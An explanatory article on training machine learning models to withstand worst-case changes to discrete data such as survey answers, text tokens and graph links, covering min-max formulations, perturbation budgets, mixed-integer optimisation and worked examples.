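# Training Models against Worst-Case Changes to Discrete Data: Exact Optimisation and Adversarial Training

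## What does it mean to train a model for the worst case?

Robust training fits a machine learning model so that it still performs well when its input data change in harmful ways. The person training the model first specifies which changes to guard against. Training then looks for the model that performs best under the most damaging of those changes, whereas ordinary training looks for the model that performs best on the original data. The subject draws on machine learning and operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. It takes a particular form when the data are discrete, meaning that an entry can change only in whole steps, as with a ticked box, a category on a form, a word in a sentence or a link between two accounts.

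*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier that predicts a person's risk of homelessness from survey answers to show how data can change while the facts behind them stay the same. If an agency rephrases a question or moves the interview to another place, people may answer differently even though their housing situation hasn't changed.

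Los Angeles offers a real example. Agencies there ranked people for housing help with a questionnaire of 35 multiple-choice questions, the VI-SPDAT. A three-year community research project revised it and published its findings as CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). Of the 45 service providers who answered the project's survey, more than two-thirds named the sensitivity of the questions as a serious obstacle, and 52% named clients' trust. Interviewers often went through the questionnaire at a first meeting, before any trust could form. The team used past records to select and weight 19 questions, and a board that included people who had been homeless then reworded most of them. So the weights come from answers to the old wording, while the agencies would apply them to answers to the new one. The team expected people to be more forthcoming as a result,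 and asked for regular checks of the data. (Its model predicts "adverse events" such as jail, hospital stays and death, and not homelessness itself, but the difficulty is the same.)

### From ordinary loss to worst-case loss

Suppose there are $n$ records. Record $i$ consists of the answers $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, here "at risk" or "not at risk". A model $f_\theta$ turns answers into a prediction, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, such as the weight of each question. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest one, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training picks the parameters with the smallest total loss:

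$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is a sensible thing to do as long as the records the model meets later resemble the ones in the sum. The worst-case version, as Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, write it, adds an alteration $u_i$ to each record and a maximum over all the alterations that the trainer has decided to allow:

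$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+u_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$, also called an uncertainty set in robust optimisation, contains all the altered versions of the data that the model should withstand. The inner problem is to find the permitted alteration that most worsens a fixed model's result. The outer problem is to choose the model whose result under its own worst alteration is best. The worst alteration is found separately for each model because two models can have different weak points, and a single damaged copy of the data cannot expose both. The labels $y_i$ stay unchanged throughout.

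A small invented example shows how the two kinds of training can select different rules. Ten people answer three yes-or-no questions. Four are at risk and answer yes to everything, and four are not at risk and answer no to everything. The ninth person is at risk but says yes only to the first question, and the tenth is not at risk but says yes only to the second and third. Rule A flags anyone who says yes to the first question. Rule B flags anyone who says yes at least twice. On the original answers, Rule A classifies all ten people correctly and Rule B classifies eight correctly, so ordinary training selects Rule A.

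If one answer per person can flip, flipping the first answer makes Rule A wrong about all ten people. Rule B still classifies its eight people correctly, because after one flip a person with three yeses still has two, and a person with none has only one. Worst-case accuracy, the share of records still classified correctly after the most damaging permitted change, is 0% for Rule A and 80% for Rule B.

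### Attacks and distribution shifts

On one reading of the formula, the maximum is a person. An attacker who knows the finished model picks the alteration that makes it fail. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) describes an early discrete case, which Globerson and Roweis studied in 2006: the attacker may set up to a certain number of features to zero, such as pixels in an image, and chooses them separately for each record. Separate choices simplify the mathematics. If every record has its own set of permitted alterations $U_i$, and no choice for one record restricts the choice for another, then the worst total is the total of the individual worsts:

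$$\max_{u\in U_1\times\cdots\times U_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+u_i),y_i\big)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{u_i\in U_i}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+u_i),y_i\big).$$

The inner problem then falls apart into $n$ small ones.

On the other reading, the data in use differ from the training data without anyone choosing the changes. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*. In the first, the mix of people changes, as when researchers train a model on paid online workers and apply it to the whole population. In the second, the entries themselves change, as with the reworded survey. Only this kind fits the formula directly. Sun and colleagues describe their version of it as a conditional shift. The answers that people with a given label tend to give may change,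 but the share of people with each label does not, since the definition of homelessness does not depend on how an interviewer collects the answers.

For a shift, a limit on each record separately can be too gloomy. It allows every respondent to change the one answer that does most harm, all at the same time. An alternative is a single limit for the whole dataset, which is what Justin, Aghaei and colleagues use for their trees. The records then compete for a common allowance and the inner problem no longer splits up. In the example of the ten people the choice of limit decides which rule wins, if several of the flips may fall on one person:

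| People classified correctly, out of 10 | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 10 | 8 |
| One flip for each person | 0 | 8 |
| Two flips in the whole dataset | 8 | 7 |
| Six flips in the whole dataset | 4 | 5 |

If only two flips are allowed in total, Rule A is more robust, because each flip makes it wrong about one person and Rule B was already wrong about two. By convention, attacks are paired with limits per record and shifts with limits per dataset, but they don't have to be. A single attacker with limited means may tamper with many records, and a shift can affect each record independently.

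The maximum loss also means something different for attacks and for shifts. A capable attacker looks for the worst alteration, so the maximum is a forecast of the actual loss. A shift, such as a change in how questions are worded, isn't chosen to increase the loss, so the maximum is only an upper bound. It holds if the shift lies in the set, and the actual loss may be much lower. A trainer could average over likely shifts instead, but that requires probabilities, which are often unknown. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) notes that, for uncertainty in general, a set of possibilities may be the only reasonable description when information about the distribution is missing.

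Real cases can be a mixture. In an interview with the CESTTRR team, a provider mentioned agency discussions about "helping a client increase their housing score", and described explaining the questions in advance so that clients could prepare their answers. The answers are then no longer independent of the score, even though nobody is attacking a model.

### What makes data discrete

Integer features are the simplest case. A count of hospital visits can go from 2 to 3 but not to 2.4. Categorical features have no order, and are usually given to models in a one-hot encoding, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the category's position. If the possible sleeping places are shelter, car and street, then "shelter" becomes $(1,0,0)$ and "street" becomes $(0,0,1)$. The alteration $u=(-1,0,1)$ turns "shelter" into "street". It changes two numbers but only one feature, and most other changes to those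 two numbers produce a row that represents no category. Sun and colleagues use an encoding with one position fewer than there are categories, and a row of zeros represents the category without a position.

The natural measure of an alteration is therefore often the number of fields it changes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses this measure for the categorical fields of a census dataset. The adversary may change zero, one or two of them, and may also move the numerical features by a limited distance.

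Text is also discrete: a language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker replaces, inserts or deletes some of these tokens, so the plus sign in $x_i+u_i$ stands for an edit. In a graph, such as a network of accounts, each pair of nodes is either linked or not, and an attacker adds or removes links.

These sets are finite, but they can be too large to search exhaustively. A form with 19 yes-or-no questions allows 524,288 different answer sheets for one person, and a hundred such forms allow $2^{1900}$ combinations. Discrete data also rules out searching in small steps. An attack on an image can brighten a pixel very slightly, check whether the loss increases, and continue in the same direction, but there is no value between "shelter" and "street". A common workaround is to allow intermediate values during the search for the worst case.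 *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for example, lets a one-hot row take any non-negative values that add up to 1, such as $(0.5,0,0.5)$, which would represent a person half in a shelter and half on the street.

### Two origins

Operations researchers first studied the problem of how to make a plan when the numbers that go into it, such as prices or demands, are uncertain. In the early 1970s, Soyster proposed a model that protected against a deviation in every number at once. In the late 1990s, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and separately El Ghaoui and colleagues, showed that a computer could solve the worst-case problem efficiently for many useful shapes of uncertainty set (the set of values the numbers might take). *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) collects the main results of the decade that followed.

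Much of this success rests on duality, a way of turning a maximisation into a minimisation with the same optimal value. Let $w$ be the plan and $u$ the uncertain numbers, and suppose that the cost is $w^\top u$ and that linear inequalities $Du\le d$ describe the uncertainty set. If that set is non-empty and bounded, then

$$\max_{u}\,\{\,w^\top u : Du\le d\,\}\;=\;\min_{p}\,\{\,d^\top p : D^\top p = w,\ p\ge 0\,\}.$$

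The dual minimises over new variables $p$, one for each inequality. The planner already minimises over $w$, so the two minimisations merge into one over $w$ and $p$. This removes the opponent's maximisation, and an ordinary solver can handle the resulting problem. For discrete sets the equality usually fails, and the dual gives only a bound. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) describes a well-known exception, in which at most $\Gamma$ of the uncertain numbers deviate. When the effects of the deviations add up, the worst case consists of the $\Gamma$ largest effects, and allowing fractional selections does not change the answer. The loss of a decision tree or a neural network does not have this simple additive form.

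Machine learning arrived at the same formula from security. Researchers had found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and a series of defences followed whose guarantees were unclear. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to state the goal first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

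Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, $L$ is the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes to a single input. Replacing the expectation with an average over the training records gives the formula for separate choices above, up to a factor of $n$. The paper traces such formulations back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. It interprets the inner maximum as the problem of attacking a network and the outer minimum as that of training a robust one. Adversarial training alternates between the two, searching for damaging changes and then updating the model on those it finds.

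The traditions differ in how they approach the inner problem. A small worst-case loss guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds, but only if the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. They took this as good evidence that the search was adequate, but conceded that isolated worse points could exist. Their evidence also concerns pixels, which can vary continuously. Operations researchers prefer to prove that they have found the maximum, and for discrete data this leads them to use different tools.

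### Optimisation with whole numbers

Mixed-integer optimisation covers problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It suits discrete data and models built from yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a decision tree uses a particular test at a branch. The basic technique is relaxation, which means enlarging the set of permitted choices, typically by allowing fractions, and solving the easier problem that results. If the aim is to minimise errors, the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the true one.

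Solvers build on this with branch-and-bound. Suppose the best tree found so far makes 12 errors and the relaxation shows that no tree can make fewer than 9. The difference is the optimality gap, here 3 errors, or 25% of the best result so far. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, say 0.4, splits the problem into one part where the variable is 0 and another where it is 1, and relaxes each part again. It discards any part whose bound is 12 or more, because that part cannot contain a better tree. If the solver finds a better tree, it replaces the old one. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that no tree is better than the one it has. If time runs out earlier, the remaining gap is the most by which that tree could still be improved.

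How long this takes depends heavily on how close the relaxation is to the original problem. According to Justin, Sun and colleagues, this closeness often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does. In one formulation of a related task, fitting a model while discarding outliers, they note that the relaxed problem has an optimal value of zero for any data. The bound is therefore useless, and problems with only a few hundred records are hard to solve.

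The effect of relaxing a min-max problem also depends on which side is relaxed. Allowing fractions in the outer problem makes the model look better than any real model can be. In the inner problem, fractions give the opponent alterations that cannot occur, such as the person half in a shelter, and so make the damage look worse. A model that withstands this enlarged set of alterations also withstands the real one, but it may be needlessly cautious. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues report that such approximations typically give poor, conservative solutions.

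A model trained for the worst case loses accuracy on unaltered data even when the set is exactly right. In machine learning, this loss is the price of robustness, a term from the title of Bertsimas and Sim's paper. For Rule B, the loss is two people in ten. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis illustrate the trade-off with a portfolio problem of ten assets and 300 monthly returns, in which they compared three robust models with an exact model fitted to the historical returns. The exact model did best on those returns, though two of the robust models came close. After random changes of up to 2% in the returns, one of the robust models always beat it. The robust model that had done worst on the original data was the least affected by the changes.

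## How are the possible alterations written down?

The min-max formula does not specify the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$, so the person training the model has to choose it. If the set omits alterations that will occur, the model has no protection against them, but guarding against alterations that never occur makes it less accurate. In the definitions below, $x_{if}$ is the entry in field $f$ of record $i$, $u_{if}$ is the change to that entry, and each record has $d$ fields.

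### A ball around each record

Research on images usually limits the distance between the original record and the altered one. The permitted changes to record $i$ then form a ball:

$$U_i=\{\,u_i\in\mathbb{R}^d:\ \|u_i\|_p\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

$p$ determines how the distance combines the changes to individual entries. For $p=1$ the distance is the sum of their sizes, for $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest single change. The ball for $p=\infty$ is a box, since every entry can move by up to $\epsilon$ independently. For a person aged 40 with two hospital visits and $\epsilon=1$, the box runs from 39 to 41 years and from one to three visits. It contains nine whole-number records and infinitely many others with values such as 2.4 visits. According to Justin and colleagues, earlier methods for robust decision trees used real-valued balls of this kind.

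A box suits categories even less well. Around "shelter", encoded as $(1,0,0)$, a box with $\epsilon=0.5$ contains $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ and many other fractional rows, but neither "car" nor "street". With $\epsilon=1$ it contains both, but also $(1,1,1)$, which would mean that a person sleeps in all three places, and $(0,0,0)$, which would mean that they sleep in none of them.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out a problem of scale when straight-line distance is applied to data that mix categories and numbers. A switch from one category to another always covers a distance of $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, while a numerical field can change by any amount, however small. If the numerical fields run from 0 to 1, a radius of $\sqrt{2}$ permits a change of category but also lets two numerical fields cross their entire ranges together. A radius of 0.1 keeps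 the numbers close to their original values but rules out every change of category.

The impossible records occur in practice. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied HopSkipJumpAttack, an attack designed for images, to 1,000 records of network traffic. One field holds the connection's state. Each record has exactly one state, so the field's one-hot entries should add up to 1,000 across the sample. After the attack, values in that field reached 247,739. A version of the attack that preserved the data's structure kept the field valid and took little extra time.

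A simple repair, used in *Boundary on the Table* (2025), is to keep the ball and discard whatever lies outside a set of valid records. This still uses distance to measure how serious an alteration is. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that distance is the right measure. Attacks on images stay within a small distance so that a human viewer notices nothing. In a table of payments, it is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 or from an Android phone to an iPhone is noticeable, and a fraudster may not care whether it is, as long as the payment goes through.

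### Counting the changes

The Hamming distance between two records is the number of fields in which they differ. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of valid records, a limit of $k$ changed fields gives

$$U_i=\{\,u_i:\ x_i+u_i\in\mathcal{X},\ \ \#\{f:u_{if}\neq0\}\le k\,\}.$$

For the form with 19 yes-or-no questions and $k=2$, the set contains the original sheet, 19 sheets with one changed answer and 171 with two, for a total of 191 out of 524,288 possible sheets. Because $k$ limits only the number of changed entries, a rise from two hospital visits to three counts the same as a rise from two to forty. This is not a problem for categories that have no order.

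Words have no order either, but few words can replace a given word without spoiling the sentence. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, therefore give each position $j$ in a text $x$ its own list $S(x,j)$ of permitted words, which includes the original word. The perturbation set contains every text that takes one word from each list:

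$$B(x)=\{\,\tilde{x}:\ \tilde{x}_j\in S(x,j)\ \text{for every position } j\,\}.$$

In one example from a film review, "best" may become "better", "made" may become "delivered" and "films" may become "movies". These three choices alone give eight versions. Reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, have a median of $10^{31}$ versions and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

The lists of substitutes build on earlier work by Alzantot and colleagues. Each list starts with a word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors (numerical representations of words), adjusted so that opposites lie far apart. A language model then filters out substitutes that make the text much less probable. The earlier attack replaced one word at a time and recalculated the lists from the altered text, so one substitution could change which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues avoid this because the resulting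 set of possible alterations is hard to define. Their lists depend only on the original text, so the choice at one position does not restrict the choice at another.

Researchers can also combine word lists with a limit on the number of changes. *SAFER* (2020) permits at most $R$ words to change, each to a listed synonym. For a text with 35 replaceable words and seven synonyms for each, the lists alone allow about $4\times10^{31}$ versions, and a limit of two changed words reduces this to 29,401.

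### Prices and budgets

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with what an alteration costs the attacker. If $c_f(a,b)$ is the cost of changing field $f$ from $a$ to $b$, and $\mathcal{F}_i$ contains the records that the attacker is able to produce from record $i$, then

$$U_i=\Big\{\,u_i:\ x_i+u_i\in\mathcal{F}_i,\ \ \sum_{f} c_f(x_{if},\,x_{if}+u_{if})\le\epsilon\,\Big\}.$$

Suppose a new email address costs a fraudster 20 cents, a different type of payment card $8 and a different phone $60. A budget of $10 pays for the address and the card but not for the phone. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, which an ordinary distance cannot express. The defender has to guess the prices, but only needs a lower bound on them. A model that withstands every change an attacker could afford at the guessed prices also withstands an attacker who has to pay more.

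The budget can also depend on how much the attacker would gain. An attacker who gains $g_i$ from a successful attack on record $i$, and wants a profit of at least $\tau$, will spend up to $\epsilon_i=g_i-\tau$. With $\tau=\$50$, this is $150 for a fraudulent payment of $200 and $1,950 for one of $2,000. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, defences that gave every record the same budget could reduce robustness against attackers who valued some records more than others.

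*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) also uses dollar budgets, set at $10, $1 and $100 on three financial datasets. Models trained with its method were more robust to attacks within these budgets than models trained against a plain $p=1$ ball. This counts in favour of using prices, though the two methods differed in more than the perturbation set.

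To train quickly, Kireev and colleagues have to enlarge their set of possible alterations to include fractional categories. In their example, a field has four categories and the cheapest change costs 2. In the enlarged set, cost is proportional to the distance moved, so a full switch costs 2 and a row halfway between two categories costs 1. A budget of 1 therefore allows half a switch, although it is too small for any real one. Every full switch in the enlarged set also has the cost of the cheapest one, so a category that really costs 10 to reach is counted as costing 2.

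For distribution shifts there is no attacker with a wallet, but prices can still express which changes are more plausible. The set that Justin and colleagues use for integer data has one budget for the whole table:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\,u\in\mathbb{Z}^{n\times d}:\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{f=1}^{d}\gamma_{if}\,|u_{if}|\le\epsilon\,\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma_{if}$ is the weight of moving an entry by one step, and the weights of all changes may add up to at most $\epsilon$. Suppose a step has weight 1 for a question about drug use and 3 for the number of children, and $\epsilon=6$. The data may then contain six one-step changes to answers about drug use, two to the number of children, or three to drug use and one to the number of children. These changes can fall on one person or several. Weights can also differ between people, for instance if one group is more likely to answer a reworded question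 differently.

For categories, the set also requires that no entry is negative and that each row adds up to 1, which keeps each one-hot row valid. Switching from "shelter" to "street" changes two entries, so its cost is the sum of their costs. The set is closely related to a Wasserstein ball, which limits the average cost of moving probability and so allows part of a record's probability to move.

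### Separate limits and shared limits

Suppose a model classifies five records correctly, and the minimum costs of altering them so that it gets them wrong are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. With a budget of 3 for each record, the model fails on four of them, at a total cost of 7. With a single budget of 3 for all five, it fails on only two, because that leaves 1 and the third alteration needs 2.

The weakness of a shared budget is that all of it may go to one record. A shared budget of 7 also makes the model fail on four of the five records, but it allows an alteration of size 7 to a single record, which a limit of 3 per record would rule out. This matters little if the loss only counts errors, but it matters more if the loss keeps growing as a prediction gets worse, as in logistic regression.

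Work on graphs often combines the two kinds of limit. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, divide the possible links into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot touch, and fragile ones, which the attacker can include or leave out. If all existing links are fixed, the attacker can only add links. If the fragile links are exactly the existing ones, the attacker can only remove them. Let $E$ be the original set of links, $\tilde{E}$ the altered set, and $E_v$ and $\tilde{E}_v$ the links in each that start at node $v$. A global budget $B$ and local budgets $b_v$ then require

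$$|\tilde{E}\setminus E|+|E\setminus\tilde{E}|\le B,\qquad |\tilde{E}_v\setminus E_v|+|E_v\setminus\tilde{E}_v|\le b_v\ \ \text{for every } v.$$

Four accounts that can follow one another have 12 possible links. If all are fragile and $B=2$, the set contains 79 graphs, including the original. A local budget of one change per account removes the 12 graphs in which both changed links start at the same account and leaves 67.

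*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) sets separate limits for additions and deletions, and can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls. For example, a fake account can easily follow a thousand others, but it cannot make them stop following each other.

Schuchardt and colleagues study models that label all the nodes of one graph, and their main result shows how pessimistic it can be to treat the nodes separately. Earlier certificates took each node alone and proved, where possible, that no permitted change to the graph would change its label. Adding up these results implicitly lets the attacker use a different altered graph for each node. But there is only one graph, and an attack on some nodes may need a link that an attack on others needs to be absent. Schuchardt and colleagues instead count how many labels are sure to survive in any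 single altered graph. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, this raised the average number of changes to node features that they could certify from 7 to 351. The model and the attacker's limits stayed the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the proof.

### One-sided changes, fixed fields and rules

Some shifts have a known direction. If an agency rewords a question to make it less sensitive, people may admit to more but are unlikely to admit to less. Justin and colleagues express this with the condition $u_{if}\ge0$. Suppose that in the example of the ten people, one answer per person can change, but only from no to yes. In the worst case, Rule A, which uses only the first question, is now right about five people instead of none. Rule B, which requires two yeses, is still right about eight.

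Other fields cannot change at all, such as a date of birth that an agency takes from an official document. Setting $u_{if}=0$ prevents the attacker from changing them. In a dataset of about 600,000 card payments, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change only the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. In a dataset of home-loan applications, they let the attacker change 28 of the 33 fields they used.

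Rules can also link several fields. For example, a person with no children cannot have a youngest child aged four. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, warns that automated checks or experts often catch alterations that break such rules. An evaluation that includes such alterations therefore overstates the danger. The benchmark TabularBench filters them out.

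Writing the rules by hand is difficult for a table with many fields. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which extracts some of the rules from the data. These are denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values across two records, such as the same postcode with different cities. The attack checks each altered record with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and adjusts the records that break a rule. Extracted rules may forbid a legitimate combination that is rare enough to be missing from the data, which makes the perturbation set too small.

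Links between fields also affect which changes the limit allows. Suppose a form asks whether a person has children and, separately, how many. Going from "no, 0" to "yes, 2" changes two fields, and changing only one gives a contradiction, so both fields are in effect fixed when $k=1$. Kireev and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing fields that do not depend on each other.

### From probabilities to a budget

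A dataset-wide budget needs numbers for $\gamma_{if}$ and $\epsilon$, and few people have a feeling for what a budget of 10 means. Justin and colleagues derive both from a question that a domain expert can answer: how probable is it that this entry will stay the same? Call this probability $\rho_{if}$. For an integer without known bounds, they assume that the size of the change follows a geometric distribution, in which each further step is less probable by the same factor:

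$$P(|u_{if}|=k)=\rho_{if}\,(1-\rho_{if})^{k},\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

They choose the distribution by the principle of maximum entropy, which means using the one with the fewest assumptions beyond what is known. Increases and decreases are equally probable.

The next step borrows from hypothesis testing. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable a given alteration of the whole table is with how probable the most likely outcome is, namely no change at all. The alteration belongs to the perturbation set if the ratio is at least $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the trainer selects:

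$$\frac{\prod_{i,f}\rho_{if}(1-\rho_{if})^{|u_{if}|}}{\prod_{i,f}\rho_{if}}\ \ge\ \lambda^{n}.$$

The factors $\rho_{if}$ cancel. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum:

$$\sum_{i,f}|u_{if}|\,\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_{if}}\ \le\ -n\log\lambda .$$

This is the earlier budget constraint with $\gamma_{if}=\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_{if}}$ and $\epsilon=-n\log\lambda$. An entry that is almost certain to stay the same has a very large $\gamma_{if}$, so a fixed field is the limiting case $\rho_{if}=1$. At $\lambda=1$ the budget is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training.

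For $n=100$ records and $\lambda=0.9$, the budget is $-100\ln0.9\approx10.5$. If every entry stays the same with probability 0.9, one step costs $\ln10\approx2.3$, and the budget pays for four steps in the whole table. At a probability of 0.6, a step costs about 0.92 and the budget pays for eleven. The formulas for other kinds of entry follow from the same test:

| Kind of entry | Price of one change | Changes affordable at $\rho=0.9$ | Changes affordable at $\rho=0.6$ |
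|---|---|---|---|
| Integer without bounds, one step | $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ | 4 | 11 |
| Yes or no | $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ | 4 | 25 |
| Three categories | $\log\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}$ | 3 | 9 |

Changing a feature with three categories has a higher cost than changing a yes-or-no feature because the probability of a change, $1-\rho$, is split between two alternatives, making each less likely. When $\rho=0.5$, a yes-or-no feature is as likely to change as to stay the same, so changing it has zero cost.

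The parameter $\lambda$ is not a confidence level, meaning the probability that the set contains the shift. At $\rho=0.9$, an unbounded integer moves by 0.11 steps on average, so a table of 100 records with a single field would be expected to move about 11 steps in total, while the budget covers four. If shifts followed the assumed distribution, about 98% of them would fall outside the set. With ten fields, the expected total rises to 111 steps, but the budget still covers four because it grows with the number of records, not fields.

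The set can still be useful, because four changes in the most damaging places can do more harm than eleven random ones, many of which will not affect any prediction. But $\lambda$ does have to be chosen by trial. Justin and colleagues suggest cross-validation: training with several values and comparing the results on data held back from training. On unaltered held-back data, models with little or no robustness would tend to score best, so the comparison needs shifted data, real or simulated.

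### When the true label changes too

All these sets keep the label $y_i$ fixed while the record changes. If the alteration is large enough, the label may no longer be right, and robust training then teaches the model to give a wrong answer. In the example of the ten people, if two answers per person can change, someone with three yeses and someone with three noes can both end up with a single yes. No rule can classify that sheet correctly for both of them. In the worst case, a rule can then classify at most five of the ten people correctly, which it does by giving everyone the same label.

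Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured the problem for graphs. They generated random graphs in which each node belongs to one of two classes and the probability of a link depends on whether both ends belong to the same class. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate the more probable class of a node in any altered graph. They compared a trained model $f$ with this ideal classifier, $g$. An altered graph $\tilde{G}$ counts as a genuine attack only if $f$ and $g$ agreed on the original graph and, on $\tilde{G}$, the prediction of $f$ changes while that of $g$ does not. If instead the prediction of $g$ changes and that of $f$ does not, they call the model over-robust.

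For most nodes, the usual limits on added and removed links allowed many graphs in which the node's more probable class had changed. Most nodes in real networks have few links, so even a low limit can allow a node to be cut off from all its neighbours. Every graph neural network that Gosch and colleagues tested was over-robust, which a conventional test would have counted as a success. They also proved that, if the perturbation set excludes graphs on which $g$ changes its answer, a classifier for a newly added node can be as accurate and as robust as possible at the same time. Some of the accuracy lost in making models robust may therefore be due to badly chosen perturbation sets. However, excluding these graphs requires knowing $g$, and if $g$ were known for real data, there would be no need to train a model.

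For text, the usual approach is to permit only edits that preserve the label. Jia and colleagues rely on Alzantot and colleagues' finding that human judges gave the altered texts the same label as the originals. This is good evidence about the texts the judges read, but people cannot check all $10^{31}$ versions of a review, and several substitutions that are harmless individually may together change its meaning.

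For surveys, people who know how the data arise have to set the limits. Justin and colleagues explicitly assume that the shift changes the entries but not the labels. This is reasonable for a reworded question, but it fails if the answer changes because the person has moved from the street into a shelter, since the move may well change the risk. An expert who sets $\rho_{if}$ should therefore consider only how often an answer would change while the facts stay the same.

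Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement that an alteration preserve the meaning of the record. They count any alteration that an attacker can make and afford as a threat. This is convincing for fraud, because a stolen card remains stolen whatever phone the thief uses, but less convincing for loans. An applicant who changes a field by actually paying off a debt has become a better credit risk, and a model that ignores the change is wrong.

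For some mathematical problems, the label of the altered record can be calculated. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, do this for neural networks that predict whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Take the formula

$$(v_1\lor v_2\lor\lnot v_3)\land(v_1\lor v_3),$$

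which is true if $v_1$ and $v_3$ are true and $v_2$ is false. An attacker may add or delete terms freely, as long as each bracket keeps at least one term that this assignment makes true. Deleting $v_2$ and $\lnot v_3$ from the first bracket leaves $v_1$, so the formula is still satisfiable and no solver is needed to confirm it. For the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, Geisler and colleagues add new places under a condition that determines the new shortest route. The correct answer then changes along with the record, and the loss compares the network's output with the new answer. With sets like these, a larger budget can never make the label wrong.

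## Why is the discrete problem hard?

A form with 20 fields and five possible answers per field allows about 95 trillion different records. If an alteration may change at most three fields, the number of versions of one record, including the original, is

$$1+20\cdot4+\binom{20}{2}4^2+\binom{20}{3}4^3=1+80+3{,}040+72{,}960=76{,}081.$$

If at most three fields can change, each record has about 76,000 altered versions, and a computer can try them all in a moment. A dataset of 100 such records has about $10^{488}$ altered versions, but if the limit applies to each record separately, the inner problem can be solved one record at a time with 7.6 million checks in total. If the limit is ten fields instead of three, each record has about 250 billion versions.

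For some models, a computer can find the worst of $10^{23}$ alterations almost instantly, so the size of the perturbation set alone doesn't determine how hard the problem is.

### When sorting is enough

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. Let the features be yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, and let the label $y$ be $1$ for "at risk" and $-1$ for "not at risk". The score is $s(x)=b+\sum_f w_f x_f$, and the classifier predicts "at risk" if the score is positive. The margin $y\,s(x)$ is then positive when the prediction is right. Flipping answer $f$ lowers the margin by

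$$a_f=y\,w_f\,(2x_f-1),$$

whatever the other answers are. The damage of several flips is therefore the sum of their separate damages, and the worst alteration with at most $k$ flips consists of the $k$ largest positive values of $a_f$.

Take a person who is at risk, and a classifier with $b=-1$ and four features:

| Feature | Answer | Weight | Damage of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4 | 4 |
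| 2 | no | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | no | 1 | −1 |

The margin is $-1+4+2=5$. One flip can lower it only to 1, so the prediction stays correct. Two flips can lower it to −2, which makes the prediction wrong. A third lowers it to −4, and an attacker would not flip the fourth answer because that would raise the margin.

With 1,000 features and ten flips there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ combinations, but the attacker only has to sort 1,000 numbers. The form with 20 fields is no harder. The attacker finds the most damaging of the four other answers for each field, then changes the three fields where those answers do the most damage. This requires computing 80 numbers instead of checking 76,081 records.

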